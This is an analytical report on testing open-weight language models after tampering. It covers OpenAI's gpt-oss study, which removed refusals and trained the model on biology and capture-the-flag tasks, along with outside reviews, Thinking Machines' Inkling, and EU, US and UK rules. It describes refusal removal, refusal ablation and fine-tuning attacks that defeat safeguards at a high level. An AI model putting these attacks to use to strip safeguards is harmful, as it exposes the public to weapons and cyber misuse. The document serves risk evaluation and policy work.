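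Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the refusals and adding the browser, while the specialised training added relatively little. An attacker with much less money could therefore probably get close to OpenAI's result. The researchers also used more computing on the tacit knowledge questions, by having the model answer each one several times and taking the most common answer, but the score didn't rise.

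OpenAI also worked with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. On four automated tests, the modified gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average and, with a browser, about 3–5 percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528, a Chinese open-weight model. SecureBio ran a wider assessment, which included design tasks and manual red-teaming, and found the modified model generally better than DeepSeek's but less reliable and thorough than o3.

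### Did filtering the training data help?

OpenAI had filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology-related datasets. To test whether the halving had reduced the model's biology ability, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had kept the full datasets. They used the same training to remove both models' refusals. gpt-oss did no worse at biology than its general ability would predict, which suggests the halving did not work.

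This appears to be the evidence behind Casper and colleagues' remark that filtering was ineffective in gpt-oss. It's weaker than the evidence from O'Brien and colleagues' matched models, because gpt-oss and o4-mini may differ in other ways and because halving a dataset is a much smaller change than removing it.

The OpenAI paper suggests that attackers may not gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology text, since filtering some of it out lowered the model's scores so little. But it also lists restoring the filtered documents among the methods that might raise the scores further. The researchers didn't try this, so the question is still open.

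### The cybersecurity results

For cybersecurity, the researchers trained the model to solve capture-the-flag challenges from a computer terminal. In these challenges, the player breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden string of text. The researchers used 264 high-school, college and uncategorised challenges for training and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. They gave the model a browser but blocked websites that contained solutions. They also tested it on five cyber ranges, which are emulated networks where an attacker has to chain several steps.

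The training achieved little. On the professional challenges, the specialised model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error. In the model card's version of the test, it came three percentage points below o3. (The paper calls its error bars 95% confidence intervals, but a footnote describes a calculation that would give 90% intervals.)

No model solved a cyber range without help. This suggests that all the models lacked important skills, but a test on which every model scores zero can't show whether tampering brought a model closer to success.

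The original model never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. The browser was little use because the model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and what it found helped only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early. The researchers also tried other ways of training and prompting the model, but none added more than four points.

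An attacker can also keep retrying. To estimate how much this would help, the researchers fitted the following formula to their results:

share of challenges solved after k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α).

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α accounts for retries that fail for the same reasons. The attempts are independent if α is 1, and each retry adds less as α gets smaller. The fitted curve suggests that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set.

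The researchers think that having to make 367 attempts would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. However, they acknowledge that a well-resourced attacker searching open-source code for vulnerabilities in private might manage that many.

### How the results affected the release

OpenAI wanted to know whether the modified model reached the "High" capability threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the company's frontier safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already treated one of its closed products, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, but had judged o3 to be below the threshold. The main argument about gpt-oss then went like this:

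1. The modified gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on average.
2. OpenAI had judged that o3 was below High.
3. The modified gpt-oss was therefore probably below High too.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity.

OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. It first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out partway through the work. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to gpt-oss. The model card therefore concludes that the release wouldn't significantly advance the frontier, while the paper says it might add a small amount of new biological capability.

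SecureBio finished its tests before the two newer models came out, and it found a modest gap between the modified gpt-oss and DeepSeek's model. OpenAI's later comparisons suggested that the two newer models were competitive with the modified gpt-oss. The release of gpt-oss therefore looked less significant partly because other companies had just released strong models.

According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, the results "contributed to" the decision to release gpt-oss. The paper describes the final judgement as holistic, with threat models and available safeguards also considered. Outsiders can therefore see the test results but can't tell how much they influenced the decision.

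### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI sought outside comments on its method from SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They received an early draft of the paper and private details of the training data, and had a one-hour question session. METR (2025) says it also saw transcripts from a modified version of o4-mini, on which OpenAI had first tried the method.

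OpenAI limited METR's review to recommendations about bringing out dangerous capabilities or adding tests, and only ones OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR didn't assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release it.

Even so, the reviewers improved the study. The researchers added the training data on faulty protocols, built TroubleshootingBench from protocols that aren't available online, and separated failures caused by refusals from those caused by lack of ability. They also replaced a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated the models' performance, and retested the models.

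OpenAI says it acted on 11 of the reviewers' 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent. METR made 17 of the 22 and marked six as highly urgent. The other reviewers would then have made five recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent, which is impossible, so OpenAI and METR must have counted differently. OpenAI also says it adopted nine of METR's recommendations, but METR's table lists eight, apparently because METR considers one only partly addressed.

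That recommendation was to publish clear criteria for deciding when a model counts as High. OpenAI first replied that it makes the decision through a holistic process. When METR raised the issue again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it didn't disclose them or explain how it set them. This is METR's most important criticism, because without the thresholds nobody outside the company can check how far below High the model was.

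### Was the attacker strong enough?

OpenAI simulated a well-funded attacker, but the attack was limited in other ways. The researchers acknowledge that their training data was fairly small and left out some skills. The cybersecurity data, for example, included no real-world vulnerabilities still unknown to defenders. They used simple tools and relied mainly on one kind of training. A better-designed system, or one that combined several models, might have scored higher.

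OpenAI's model card describes the biology tests as an attempt to find the model's "upper-bound capabilities", but says the cybersecurity results are probably lower bounds. Any tampering test gives only a lower bound, including the biology tests. The researchers don't expect much more capability, mainly because gpt-oss had already gone through extensive reinforcement learning, so further training was likely to bring only targeted improvements. The disappointing cybersecurity results are consistent with this, but they don't rule out gains from better tools.

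METR points out another limitation, which is that OpenAI's threat model excluded actors with more resources than its simulated attacker. OpenAI didn't ask METR to consider such actors either. A biology start-up with those resources could retrain gpt-oss heavily for legitimate research and release the new weights, and someone else could then misuse that version without paying for the retraining.

### Were the comparisons fair?

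The researchers tampered only with gpt-oss and didn't give the other open-weight models the same tools, so the comparison understates what someone could do with the other models. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* says that the researchers didn't have the resources to modify every model, and that most of the differences favoured gpt-oss. This is a good answer if the question is whether gpt-oss added to the risk, because if an unmodified rival matches a modified gpt-oss, a modified rival would probably do at least as well.

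The cybersecurity comparison was more limited because OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3, and had no human scores or results from other open-weight models. The finding that the release wouldn't significantly advance the open-weight frontier therefore applies only to biology. In cybersecurity, the case for release depended on the model's low absolute scores.

Using o3 to represent the High threshold also has problems. METR describes o3 as close to the threshold and notes that it beat the expert scores on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. A reviewer suggested dropping ProtocolQA because it covers real laboratory troubleshooting imperfectly, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests didn't. Without it, o3 would have beaten the experts on every test, and scoring below o3 would have been much less reassuring. OpenAI's new TroubleshootingBench partly addresses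 this, since o3 scored below the experts on that as well.

Comparing each new release with the last one can also hide a gradual increase in risk. The researchers themselves warn that a series of small increases could push open-weight models past a dangerous level, and they say developers should consider absolute risk too.

### Did OpenAI judge its own work?

OpenAI chose the attacker, built the modified models, set the thresholds and decided whether to release the model. The outside reviewers gave advice but couldn't block the release. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve its account of the process. METR says that this didn't change its conclusions, but that it removed one reference to differences between the draft and the published paper because OpenAI considered the draft confidential.

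OpenAI's defence is mainly its openness about the method. It published the paper, listed the main recommendations it rejected and explained why. These disclosures make it easier to find weaknesses in the tests, but they don't replace an independent decision. Only OpenAI knows the rule it used to turn the results into a risk level, though nothing in METR's account suggests that it manipulated the results.

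### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American company led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026, followed by a smaller one, Inkling-Small. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company marketed Inkling as easy for customers to adapt rather than as the most capable model. The company therefore wants customers to modify Inkling.

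Thinking Machines accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that refusals aren't a durable safeguard once the weights are public. It says it fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and on cyberattacks. The modified models provided no new uplift (added ability to cause harm) on these tests and were comparable to existing open-weight models.

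This test is narrower than OpenAI's because the post describes removing refusals but not training the models to be better at dangerous tasks. It gives no scores or attacker budget and doesn't name the comparison models, so readers can't tell how hard the company tried or how close the results were. Removing refusals alone produced much of the gain in gpt-oss's biology scores, so the simpler test could still be informative. But a developer who runs only this test can't rule out further gains from specialised training.

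Thinking Machines also gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. FAR.AI tested dangerous capabilities in weapons and cybersecurity, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Scale AI tested general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users. The company says none of them found that the model would meaningfully increase real-world risk, or that its safeguards were meaningfully weaker than those of existing open-weight models. The post doesn't say whether any of the four modified the model, so these evaluations can't count as independent tampering tests.

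Thinking Machines considered whether a model could make harm easier without scoring higher on tests, a question the OpenAI study mostly left aside. It asked whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, or the ease of customising it, might make existing dangerous capabilities more accessible. OpenAI's researchers acknowledge that they judged marginal risk only by test scores and that factors such as ease of fine-tuning could matter. Thinking Machines was right to ask, but its post doesn't explain how it measured accessibility.

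### How common are such tests?

Before gpt-oss, developers often estimated the risk of an open-weight model by measuring how often it refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* cites the reports on Google's first Gemma models and Meta's Llama 3 as examples, and criticises them for studying only the released version of each model. Che and colleagues had similarly criticised Meta's red-teaming.

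The table compares these cases. Its last column lists details or results missing from the public accounts, though developers may have done the work without reporting it.

| Developer and model | Reported tampering | Reported result | Not reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b (2025) | Removed refusals and trained for biology and cybersecurity | Below High in both; small possible addition to open-weight biology risk | The full thresholds for High |
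| Thinking Machines, Inkling and Inkling-Small (2026) | Removed refusals | No new uplift on weapons or cybersecurity tests | Scores, attacker budget, comparison models and any specialised training |
| Meta, Llama 3 (2024) | None in its red-teaming | Refusal rates for the released model | Capability after tampering |
| Google, first Gemma models (2024) | None in OpenAI's description | Refusal rates for the released model | Capability after tampering |

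The last two rows describe 2024 models from Meta and Google and rely on what outside researchers wrote about them. These rows don't show how either company tests newer models.

The broadest evidence comes from the RAND review by Paskov and colleagues, who argue that developers largely designed their evaluations for closed models and so miss risks specific to open-weight ones. Only one of the 37 model families they reviewed met all four of their criteria for proportional evaluation, and most met none.

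These numbers suggest that the gpt-oss study is unusual, but they don't show how many developers ran tampering tests, because a family could miss a criterion for other reasons. Each family also counts equally, regardless of how many people use it. The review covers releases up to April 2026, a period that includes the release of gpt-oss but not that of Inkling.

Stephen Casper, who worked on the RAND review, is also an author of two of the main papers in favour of tampering evaluations. This doesn't make the count wrong, but a repeat count by someone less committed to the idea would be useful.

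### "Not reported" and "not done"

Developers sometimes do work that they don't publish. OpenAI, for example, says it has biology thresholds, but outsiders have never seen them. Another developer might have fine-tuned its model to remove refusals, found nothing worrying and left the experiment out of its report. It might also have found something worrying and decided that publishing the details would help attackers.

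A model card that doesn't mention tampering tests is therefore only weak evidence that the developer ran none. A customer or regulator who has only the card can't tell whether the developer tested without reporting it or never tested, and has to treat the risk as unmeasured either way.

Developers could remove much of this uncertainty by stating in a few sentences whether they tampered with the model, which kinds of tampering they tried, how much they spent and whether the result crossed a threshold. OpenAI's paper shows that a company can publish this information without releasing the modified weights or a recipe for making them. OpenAI's researchers argue that the benefits of transparency outweigh the little help a high-level description gives attackers.

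Safety work on the product around a model can also be mistaken for evidence about the model itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* mentions two examples of such work: the safeguards Z.AI puts around its hosted service, and Shieldstral, a small model from the French developer Mistral that screens text and images against written rules. Neither is evidence of what a modified Z.AI or Mistral model could do.

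### How release policies treat modified models

OpenAI applied its High threshold to the modified versions as well as the original. OpenAI repeats in its model card its long-standing view that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should include "a reasonable range of ways" a malicious party could modify the model. This supports tampering evaluations in principle but leaves open what counts as reasonable. For gpt-oss, OpenAI concentrated on reinforcement learning, which was probably a sensible way to look for higher capability but left many other kinds of modification untested.

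The version of Meta's framework described earlier allows release at "moderate" risk but not at "high". This rule offers real protection for open weights only if Meta judges the risk after realistic tampering. Otherwise, a model could be rated moderate because it refuses harmful requests, and someone could then remove those refusals. The joint framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI avoids this problem by telling developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract through fine-tuning.

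Thinking Machines hasn't set a numerical threshold. It says it will choose the most open form of access that the evidence supports, considering both the model and how well society can defend itself. Access might start with a small group using the model through an API, then widen to monitored public use, and finally to open weights. Hosted fine-tuning could come in between, letting customers adapt the model while the company monitors them and can cut them off. The company says these are options, and that a model won't automatically move through all of them.

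Inkling seems to have skipped most of these stages. Axios reported at its launch that the full weights were already on Hugging Face and that customers could fine-tune the model on the company's own service. Skipping the stages is consistent with the policy if Inkling added no material risk, but the release didn't test how they would work for a more dangerous model.

The policy also doesn't yet specify what evidence would justify moving to the next stage or make the company stop. Thinking Machines says it will publish a more detailed framework covering evaluations, access criteria and stop conditions. Until then, the company can use its fine-tuning study to inform a release, but no published result would require it to hold a model back.

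## What do laws and official frameworks require today?

None of the laws and official frameworks discussed here requires every developer of an open-weight model to tamper with it before release. The European Union comes closest, through a voluntary code that sets out one way to meet a much vaguer legal duty. To compare the texts, it helps to sort them into four classes:

- Express: developers must test a modified version of the model.
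- Implied: developers must match what realistic misusers could do, which for open weights includes modifying the model.
- General: developers must evaluate the model, but can choose whether to modify it.
- Silent: developers have no duty to evaluate what the model can do.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market ("providers"), even if they have no office there. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm from capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), providers can contest this presumption.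 The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as having systemic risk.

A provider can't contest the presumption of systemic risk by pointing to its model's safeguards. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses systemic risk, which the provider has to assess and reduce. So a provider couldn't exempt an open-weight model from the rules by showing that it refuses dangerous requests.

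Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing". It doesn't specify whether adversarial testing means fine-tuning the model or only sending it hostile prompts, so the requirement belongs in the general class. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, likewise describes the Act as relatively vague about how providers should carry out these duties.

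The compute threshold may also leave out models that matter. At the chip speed assumed earlier, OpenAI used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 30% of the threshold, in the 2.1 million chip-hours it took to train gpt-oss-120b. This rough estimate may leave out some computing that the Commission counts, such as the generation of private synthetic training data. But if it's about right, the Act doesn't presume systemic risk for a model that OpenAI thought worth testing against an attacker with a seven-figure budget. Article 55 wouldn't apply unless the Commission designated the model or found that it matched the most advanced ones.

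### Why the open-source exemption doesn't remove these duties

The Act exempts some open-source providers from keeping technical documentation for the authorities, writing documentation for businesses that build on the model, and appointing a representative in the EU if they are based elsewhere. The Commission reasons that open-source models support research and innovation, and that publishing the weights, the architecture and information about how to use the model already provides a lot of transparency. Providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because the weights don't reveal either.

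The exemption does not cover the duty to evaluate systemic risk, because that duty isn't about transparency, and it does not apply at all to models with systemic risk. A company that publishes the weights of such a model therefore has the same duties under the Act as one that keeps them private.

Many open-weight models wouldn't qualify for the exemption. According to the European Commission, a licence doesn't qualify if it allows only research use or requires a separate licence once a product has a certain number of users. The provider also can't charge for access. The licence can include proportionate terms against dangerous uses, but these won't stop someone who is willing to break them.

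### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, specifies much of what the Act leaves open. The European Commission says the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the small number of providers with systemic-risk duties. The experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 such providers. In a statement reproduced with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models could pass the compute threshold within a few years.

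Providers can choose whether to sign the Code. Those that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code. The Code also affects providers that don't sign. They must show that they comply in some other adequate way, for instance by comparing their own measures with the Code's and arguing that these are just as good. The Commission warns that providers that don't sign may get more requests for information and for access to their models.

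Appendix 3.2 of the chapter requires testers to elicit a model's capabilities with state-of-the-art techniques, such as fine-tuning, so that they don't underestimate it. They must also at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the provider's risk scenarios. If the weights will be public, those actors can fine-tune the model, so testers must do so too. A scenario with a well-funded criminal group would call for a larger attacker budget than one with a lone novice.

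Other passages deal with tamper resistance. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)", given how the provider plans to release the model. Appendix 3.3 requires providers to test their safeguards under the same kinds of pressure. How deeply they must test depends on how much they rely on the safeguard. If a provider assumes that someone will remove the refusals and shows that the model is still safe without them, it needs convincing evidence about what the model can do once they are gone, but little evidence about how long they last.

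The chapter comes closer than the other EU texts to expressly requiring tampering tests, but the requirement is still better described as implied. It gives fine-tuning attacks only as an example, and the word "or" would let the provider of a closed model argue that it needs to test only jailbreaks. This argument would be very weak for an open-weight model, because providers have to take their release strategy into account. Even so, the duty to tamper has to be inferred by applying the text to open weights, because the chapter never states it.

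The reporting rules support this reading. The glossary defines "model" to include versions with few or no safeguards. Before release, the provider must send a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. The report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk "with the model fully elicited", which is close to the safety gap. The provider must also describe how it elicited the model, so an official could see whether anyone had fine-tuned it. The public may see much less, because providers only have to publish a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

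However, the chapter doesn't set an attacker budget, a minimum number of attacks or a rule about repeating them. It names fine-tuning but not pruning, merging or refusal ablation. A provider could run one badly tuned attack and claim to have tested for fine-tuning. The AI Office could object that this fell short of the state of the art, and the failed replications described earlier would be good grounds for doing so. But it would have to argue each case separately.

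### Open release and outside evaluators in the Code

The Code lists "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails" and release strategies as possible sources of systemic risk, but it doesn't ban open release or set a separate capability threshold for it. Its examples of safeguards include holding the weights back at first. Providers must protect the weights against theft only until they publish them.

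Providers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless they have searched early and found nobody suitable, or the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model they already understand well. In the first case, the provider must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. In the second, it must compare the two models on fairly simple benchmarks and check that it can't foresee any materially different risk scenario.

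This second exception could cause trouble for open-weight models. Suppose a company wants to publish the weights of a model that scores the same on capability benchmarks as its older closed model. Publication would let people remove the safeguards. That looks like a materially different scenario, so the exception shouldn't apply, though the Safety and Security chapter doesn't address the case directly.

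Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include the model's activations and gradients (the values used to calculate changes to its weights) and the version with the fewest safeguards. The chapter doesn't explicitly give them a right to fine-tune the model. After release, providers must keep giving an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the most capable version and the one with the fewest safeguards. Providers may do this by publishing the weights, so the duty is fairly easy for an open-weight provider to meet, at least for the version it released.

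### How much testing can the EU demand?

The EU law principle of proportionality limits what regulators can ask for. A measure must be suitable for its purpose, no more burdensome than an equally effective alternative, and not clearly excessive for the benefit it brings. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) apply this test to AI evaluations in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*. Several of them work at the AI Office but write in a personal capacity.

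The lower cost of prompt tests should not prevent the Commission from requiring tampering tests for open-weight models, though a provider might argue that it does. A provider can insist on the cheaper test only if it is at least as informative, and prompt tests can't show what a modified model would do.

Proportionality limits how many tampering tests the Commission could demand. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests of simple tasks, because a model that clearly fails these is unlikely to succeed at realistic ones. More expensive tests follow if the results are worrying or unclear. For an open-weight model, this could mean first removing its refusals, then giving it a multiple-choice test, and paying for specialised training only if it does well.

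They also suggest that open-source availability could be an early sign of higher risk, and that regulators should consider the provider's size and release strategy when they weigh the burden. A small company might therefore have to do less testing than a large one for a similar model, even though an attacker could do equal damage with either. They describe how to weigh information against burden as an open problem that needs both better measurements and a normative judgement.

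### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

The Act recognises that people can modify a model into a new one but doesn't specify when they take on a provider's duties. In its guidelines, the European Commission says they do so only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier can't determine or estimate the original training compute, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

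Anyone who meets this criterion by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and fulfil all the systemic-risk duties, including evaluation. The Commission accepts that few modifications currently qualify and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

The compute criterion fits large retraining projects much better than it fits the removal of safeguards. Refusal ablation uses no training compute, yet it arguably causes a significant change in systemic risk, which is one of the changes that the Commission's broader test covers. Someone who publishes a model modified this way could therefore be a provider under the broader test but fall far short of the compute criterion.

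The European Commission's *General FAQ* makes this less likely in practice. It presents the one-third figure as the test itself and says most fine-tuning won't make developers providers. Neither document is legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation. But the Commission enforces these rules, so a modifier who stays below one third probably faces little risk of enforcement for now.

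A hobbyist who uploads a modified model for fun might also avoid a provider's obligations, because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not they charge for it. In the Commission's examples, the site that hosts the upload isn't the provider.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

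The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission has been able to enforce them only since 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, require providers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models they placed on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

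The EU delayed other parts of the Act in July 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists later dates for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, but no delay to the evaluation of general-purpose models.

Of the Commission's powers, the power to evaluate models matters most for tampering. If a provider reported only prompt tests, the Commission could fine-tune the model and check the result. With an open-weight model, it wouldn't need the provider's cooperation to get the weights. The power to recall a model is much less useful for open-weight models, because a recall doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

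The European Commission has promised a collaborative and proportionate approach to enforcement. It also plans to allow for outside evaluators still being few and their methods possibly being inconsistent at first. A provider that seriously attempted tampering tests therefore has little reason to expect a fine just for missing an attack.

### A worked case under the EU rules

Suppose a company trains a model with 405 billion parameters, using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and publishes the weights. Someone else then fine-tunes away the safeguards and posts the result online. If the company has signed the Code, the rules apply roughly as follows:

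1. Before training, the company estimates how much computing it will use. The estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP, so it must notify the Commission within two weeks.
2. At least two weeks before release, the company finalises its safety framework, including its tiers of risk and how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable.
3. Still before release, it works out how people could misuse the model. It has to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. The scenarios should include people who download the weights and modify them.
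4. Its own testers and independent evaluators measure what the model can do with elicitation that matches those people's abilities. They also test whether the safeguards withstand fine-tuning.
5. The company decides whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for weak elicitation and for safeguards that fail. It can publish the weights only if the answer is yes, and it normally sends its report to the AI Office by that date.
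6. The modifier fine-tunes the model on 300 million tokens. By the formula used earlier, this takes 6 × 405 billion × 300 million ≈ 7.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. One third of the original training compute is 10²⁵ FLOP, about 14,000 times as much. On the compute criterion, the modifier isn't a provider and doesn't have to test anything.
7. The company keeps monitoring what happens to the model, for example by watching software repositories and public forums. If it learns that its reasons for accepting the risk no longer hold, it must update its report.

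In this case, only the original provider has a clear duty to test for tampering, and it has to do so before the tampering happens. The Commission makes heavy modifiers responsible partly because the original provider "cannot reasonably foresee" how such large changes would affect the risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller changes, such as cheap fine-tuning to remove refusals, and should assess them. The guidelines don't state this conclusion, but it's hard to see who else would be responsible.

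The text leaves several questions open, and the most practical is how strong the company's simulated attacker should have been. If the company tested fine-tuning on 1 million tokens and the modifier used 300 million, the two sides could disagree about whether the test reflected what a realistic misuser would do. The company would have a better defence if it had written down its assumptions about attackers before seeing the results.

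It's also unclear whether the modified copy still counts as the company's model. The European Commission treats later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model, but says that "different considerations apply" when someone else makes the changes. The Code's definition of a model includes versions without safeguards but doesn't specify who must have made them. This matters if someone uses the copy to cause serious harm, because providers who sign the Code must report an incident within two to 15 days of learning that their model was involved, depending on the harm. Indirect involvement counts, so a cautious company would report an incident involving a modified copy.

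The legal status of someone who modifies a model is uncertain. A court could decide that removing the safeguards from a systemic-risk model significantly changes its risk, even if doing so takes little computing power. If so, an anonymous person with a rented computer would owe the Commission the same kind of evaluation as a large AI company, and that duty would be very hard to enforce.

### The United States

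American developers face state laws and voluntary federal guidance. The guidance includes *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued as a second public draft in January 2025. It advises developers to work out who might misuse a model and how, and then to measure that risk before deployment. A developer who followed this advice for an open-weight model would almost certainly have to consider people who would fine-tune it, so the draft belongs in the implied class.

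California's SB 53 has been legally binding since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and its main requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. When they release a new or substantially modified model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments and of any role outside evaluators played.

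SB 53 is a general requirement because it lets the developer choose the tests. A developer that promised tampering tests in its framework would have to carry them out, but one that promised only prompt tests could comply without modifying the model. The main duties don't apply to a hobbyist who removes a model's safeguards, because they cover only developers above a revenue threshold.

New York came closer to an express requirement. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 would have required large developers to describe how they tested whether someone could modify a model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. After negotiations with Governor Kathy Hochul, the state amended the act to follow California's approach much more closely. The amended act, which takes effect in January 2027, belongs with SB 53 in the general class.

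As introduced in 2025, another California proposal, SB 813, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. The bill left the technical standards largely to those bodies, so they could have made tampering tests a condition of certification.

US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would create a federal testing programme for the most advanced AI systems, with red teams as skilled as sophisticated malicious actors. For an open-weight model, this standard would imply that the red teams should tamper with the model, since a sophisticated attacker would have the weights and could modify them.

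The most recent federal step, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is voluntary. President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. An auditor might ask whether a company had tampered with its models, but the reported commitments don't require it.

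### China and the United Kingdom

China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has advised open-source developers to work more closely with the communities that use their models. Tse and colleagues summarise the aims as better disclosure of risks, clear lists of prohibited uses and clearer security obligations. As summarised, the recommendations concern rules and responsibilities and don't address tampering or include tests of modified models, although such tests could make a developer's risk disclosures much more useful.

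The UK has no equivalent of Article 55. DSIT, the government's technology department, set out a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI systems in its response to a consultation on AI and cybersecurity. In the same response, it repeated a promise from the 2024 King's Speech to place binding requirements on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI. The government's AI update of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI, so there is still no text of those requirements to classify.

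The UK's AI Security Institute uses elicitation experiments to model what different threat actors could get from a system, which is the same idea as the Code's duty to match misuse actors. But the institute chooses to work this way, and its practice places no duty on developers.

### The instruments compared

The table classifies each text by what it requires of the developer of an open-weight model.

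| Instrument | Legal force | What developers must or should do | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding | Evaluate models with systemic risk, including by adversarial testing | General |
| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | Match the elicitation abilities of misusers; test safeguards under pressure such as fine-tuning attacks | Implied |
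| NIST AI 800-1, second draft | Voluntary guidance | Identify likely misusers and measure the risk before deployment | Implied |
| California SB 53 | Binding | Publish and follow a framework for assessing catastrophic risk; publish summaries of assessments | General |
| California SB 813, as introduced | Bill | Seek optional certification from an approved private body | General |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Amended before taking effect | Describe tests of whether modification could increase the risk of critical harm | Express |
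| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Binding from January 2027 | Similar to California SB 53 | General |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced | Bill in Congress | Submit advanced systems to federal tests by highly skilled red teams | Implied |
| White House accord, as reported | Voluntary | Set up internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee | Silent |
| TC260 advice to open-source developers, as Tse and colleagues summarise it | Recommendation | Disclose risks and define prohibited uses | Silent |
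| UK plans for frontier AI | No bill listed by September 2026 | Nothing yet | Silent |

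## Who should run the tests, and what access do they need?

Before release, only the developer can tamper with a model without asking permission, and the developer also has the most to gain from a reassuring result. It makes most sense for the developer to run the expensive search for effective attacks, and for an independent team with the weights to repeat the best ones and try some of its own before the model is released. Outsiders rarely get the access this requires.

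### Four possible testers

The developer has the weights, the training data and staff who already know how to train the model. It can also afford the computing. At the prices assumed earlier, running all 320 fine-tuning trials in the *TamperBench* search, with 300 million tokens in each, would cost about $8,300 for a model with 6.9 billion parameters and $480,000 for one with 405 billion. Even the larger sum is small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to develop a leading model. Motivation is the harder problem, because a team that finds a dangerous result may delay its own company's launch.

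A government institute has no product to launch, and it can consult security agencies that know how real attackers work. But before a model is released, the institute can test only what the developer allows. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on third-party assessment, notes that outside access is still at the developer's discretion and is often limited to sending prompts through an API. Depending on developers for access gives an institute some reason to stay on good terms with them.

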